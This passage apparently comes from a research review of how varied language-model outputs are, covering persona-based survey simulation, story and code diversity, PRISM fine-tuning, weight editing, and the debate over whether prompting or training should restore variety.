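Conversely, a model that has learned the target distribution must also have the right diversity. The researchers prove that the gap between the two match probabilities can't exceed $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$, where the KL divergence is now an average over the target's responses. A divergence of 0.01 allows a gap of at most 0.1. The guarantee is very weak for long texts because the divergence adds up over the tokens. At 0.01 per token, a 100-token text has a total divergence of 1, so the formula permits any gap.

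Before a model reaches the target, it can err in either direction. For the choice of a single token, let $b$ be the difference between the model's average probabilities, over many training runs, and the target's. The expected ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = 1 + \frac{\text{variance} + \lVert b \rVert^2 + 2\,p \cdot b}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

The variance between runs and the squared error can only raise the ratio. The last term is negative when the model gives too little probability to the target's common tokens, as an untrained model does because it spreads its probability over all tokens. The researchers trained 10,000 small models from scratch on an invented language whose true probabilities they knew. The models trained on the least data were over-dispersed, and most of the others were too repetitive.

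### Models that vary too much

They then tested four small models from Google and Alibaba on three opinion surveys: the General Social Survey (GSS) and the American National Election Studies (ANES) from the United States, and the World Values Survey (WVS). Each prompt described a person by age, sex, education and similar traits, asked a survey question and listed the possible answers. The researchers read each answer's probability from the logits and compared these probabilities with the answers of real people who fit the same description. They also had the models write 32 programs for each of 2,647 programming problems and compared them with people's accepted contest submissions. They based the similarity of two programs on the number of edits needed to turn one's structure into the other's.

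| Model | GSS | WVS | ANES | Programs, before training | Programs, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 | 2.42 | 2.05 | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 | 2.92 | 2.53 | 1.64 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.99 | 1.04 | 1.10 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.61 | 2.02 | 1.77 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The ratios are medians, and those in the survey columns were measured before any further training. Three of the four models gave answers that were much too uniform on all three surveys, even though every prompt contained a persona. Including a fitting persona in the prompt did not reproduce the range of opinion among people who match it.

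Qwen3.5 2B had almost exactly the right diversity from the start, but its answers still didn't match the real shares. For every model and survey, at least 32% of the answers in the median case would have had to change to match them. A higher temperature could have brought the other three models' ratios down to 1 as well, since the answers are single letters from a short list. But it couldn't have corrected the shares, because temperature never changes which answer is most likely.

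Fine-tuning on real people's answers corrected both. With more than about 3,000 examples, every median ratio was within 10% of 1, and with all the data the median share of answers that would have to change fell to between 6% and 11%. The ratios also stayed close to 1 for respondents whose answers were not used in training. But very small training sets could do harm. Qwen3.5 2B's ratio on the GSS rose from 0.99 to a peak of 2.22 before it recovered.

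The over-dispersion is in the programs, where both Qwen models started below 1. It meets the paper's definition, but it may not be variety that anyone would want. Only 43% of the programs from Qwen3.5 2B and 14% of those from Qwen3.5 4B were valid Python, and the researchers discarded the rest. The remaining programs didn't have to be correct, but the human programs did. Part of the excess variety is probably error, as in Blyth and colleagues' tests of extreme penalties.

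For stories, someone has to choose what variety to aim for. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, argues that diversity means nothing until the people concerned have said which differences matter. When asked for a love story about a nurse, Claude 3.5 Haiku tends to write about a woman in a relationship with a man. A target based on who works as a nurse today would keep most of the nurses female, but one based on fair representation might not.

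### Whose job it is

Jiang and colleagues originally concluded that solutions "are needed at the model training level", so that users would get varied responses without having to do anything. They cited their finding that min-p sampling left most of the repetition in place.

Schaeffer and colleagues reply that this doesn't follow. The failure of one sampling method, whose benefit is disputed, is no evidence about prompts or other methods, and Jiang and colleagues hadn't shown that any change in training would help. Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that prompting needn't burden the user, because a provider can write the standing instructions for its own service or reword a request before the model receives it. Prompts also cost little and take effect at once, whereas only a developer can retrain a model.

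Jiang and colleagues have since softened the claim. In their revised text, they accept decoding methods as an important part of the solution and describe training as "another crucial component of a broader, multifaceted approach". They still argue that relying on decoding alone leaves users to choose and configure a method, while training can preserve variety by default.

Schaeffer and colleagues' reasoning is right, and the revision concedes most of it. But prompting by the provider is harder than it sounds. Jain and colleagues found that a blanket request for variety harms answers to factual questions, so the provider has to recognise when variety is wanted, and even the commercial models misclassified the kind of task 15% of the time. The provider would also have to vary the wording from one request to the next, as with personas. People who run open models themselves have no provider to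 do this for them. Schaeffer and colleagues' own rewordings also didn't significantly increase the number of ideas.

### What training has achieved

The positive evidence that Schaeffer and colleagues found missing now exists, at least for small models. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to write more varied stories. Their method has two parts:

1. For each of 10,000 prompts, they collected candidate texts from eight other models, grouped them by embedding, and chose a few from as many different groups as possible.
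2. During training, they added small random numbers to the model's internal representation of special tokens, such as those that mark the start of a turn. The same prompt therefore led to different stories under different noise, and the model could learn to use the noise to choose between them. They add fresh noise each time the finished model writes.

The models wrote 30 responses to each of 100 story prompts. Diversity is the average embedding distance times 100, and quality is a score out of 100 from two language models.

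| Method | Qwen, diversity | Qwen, quality | Llama, diversity | Llama, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30.2 | 36.1 | 29.9 | 36.0 |
| Verbalized sampling | 42.1 | 42.3 | 40.7 | 40.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 30.9 | 43.7 | 29.6 | 41.7 |
| Varied stories, no noise | 40.1 | 41.8 | 38.4 | 44.3 |
| PRISM | 41.4 | 51.0 | 39.6 | 48.8 |

Prompting with verbalized sampling raised diversity slightly more than PRISM did. This is evidence against the strong claim that only training can restore variety, at least when variety is measured with embeddings. PRISM led in quality by more than eight points on both models. Some of that lead is unrelated to diversity, because ordinary fine-tuning on other models' stories raised Qwen's quality by 7.6 points and left its diversity almost unchanged. Verbalized sampling seems to have been tested without such fine-tuning, so the results lack an obvious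 comparison, which is verbalized sampling on a fine-tuned model.

The noise also contributes less to diversity than the method's description suggests. Most of the gain came from the varied stories, and the noise added little more than a point. The noise had a much larger effect on quality, which is odd, since choosing between stories at random shouldn't make them better. Perhaps a model trained without the noise blends several stories into a worse one. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their training objective doesn't force the model to use the noise, and that they have only observed that it does.

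PRISM suggests that varied methods help on maths problems. Given 64 attempts per problem, an ordinarily fine-tuned Llama model solved 10% of the 2024 AIME problems at least once, and the PRISM version solved 23%. The difference is probably only four problems out of thirty, and the two models did equally well on the 2025 contest. The benefit also depends on being able to check which attempt is right.

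### Changing the weights without training

In *CreativityNeuro*, Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026) change a model's weights directly. They run the model on creative prompts, such as "Surprise me", and on others, such as "Be precise", and score each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of its input signal. They then multiply the weights that score highly only on the creative prompts by a constant slightly above 1. The method doesn't require examples of good answers.

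On the test that asks for ten unrelated nouns, six modified models reached the 94th percentile of human scores on average, compared with the 88th for prompting. The share of each model's output made up of its ten most common words fell from 25.5% to about 15%. Variety increased only slightly in longer responses. Similarity between a model's own responses fell by 2.4% for uses of everyday objects and by 5.5% for ideas for game-show challenges. A group of 720 people rated the modified models' uses for objects as more original and surprising than the unmodified models', but less useful. On these longer tasks, the researchers compared their method with another way of steering the model internally, not with a prompt, so the results don't show whether changing the weights works better than prompting.

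The modification also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by an average of 3.1 percentage points. Accuracy fell slightly further when the researchers tried to protect the weights that mattered for MMLU questions. A permanent change to the weights affects every request, including factual ones, whereas a provider can leave out a prompt. Variety "by default" is therefore not a clear advantage unless training also teaches the model when to vary. Jain and colleagues report preliminary results from such training. They used their task-specific judges to supply the reward in an existing training method that rewards diversity. Variety increased where it was wanted, and the model could learn to suppress it elsewhere.

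### A fair comparison

To compare a better prompt with further training, researchers would have to test the same model unchanged, with each remedy alone, and with both. All four versions would need the same tasks, including factual questions where variety is a fault, and each response would have to come from a fresh session. Testing both remedies together matters because their effects may add up, and if they do, the choice between them depends mostly on cost.

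Training is a one-time cost, which for PRISM includes collecting stories from eight other models, while a longer prompt adds a small cost to every request. If, hypothetically, training cost $10,000 and the extra prompt text cost $0.0002 per request, training would become cheaper after 50 million requests. A large provider could reach that number quickly, but a teacher using an open model never would. Training would become cheaper sooner if the prompt asked for five stories when the user wanted only one, because generating the other four also costs money.

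People should rate the quality without knowing which method produced each response. For PRISM, language models supplied the quality scores. The measure of variety also needs checking against human judgment. Schaeffer and colleagues compared pairs of responses that had the same idea with pairs that had different ideas. Embedding similarity was higher for the pair with the same idea about 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They recommend collecting human ratings of how similar responses to ordinary requests are, and keeping whichever automatic measure agrees best with those ratings.

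The last requirement is a set of human responses to the same prompts, with evidence that people wrote them without a chatbot. In the survey experiment, comparison with real answers showed that three models were too uniform and that one already had about the right spread. The story experiments have no such reference, so nobody can tell whether PRISM's diversity score of 41 is still too low or already higher than a group of human writers would get.
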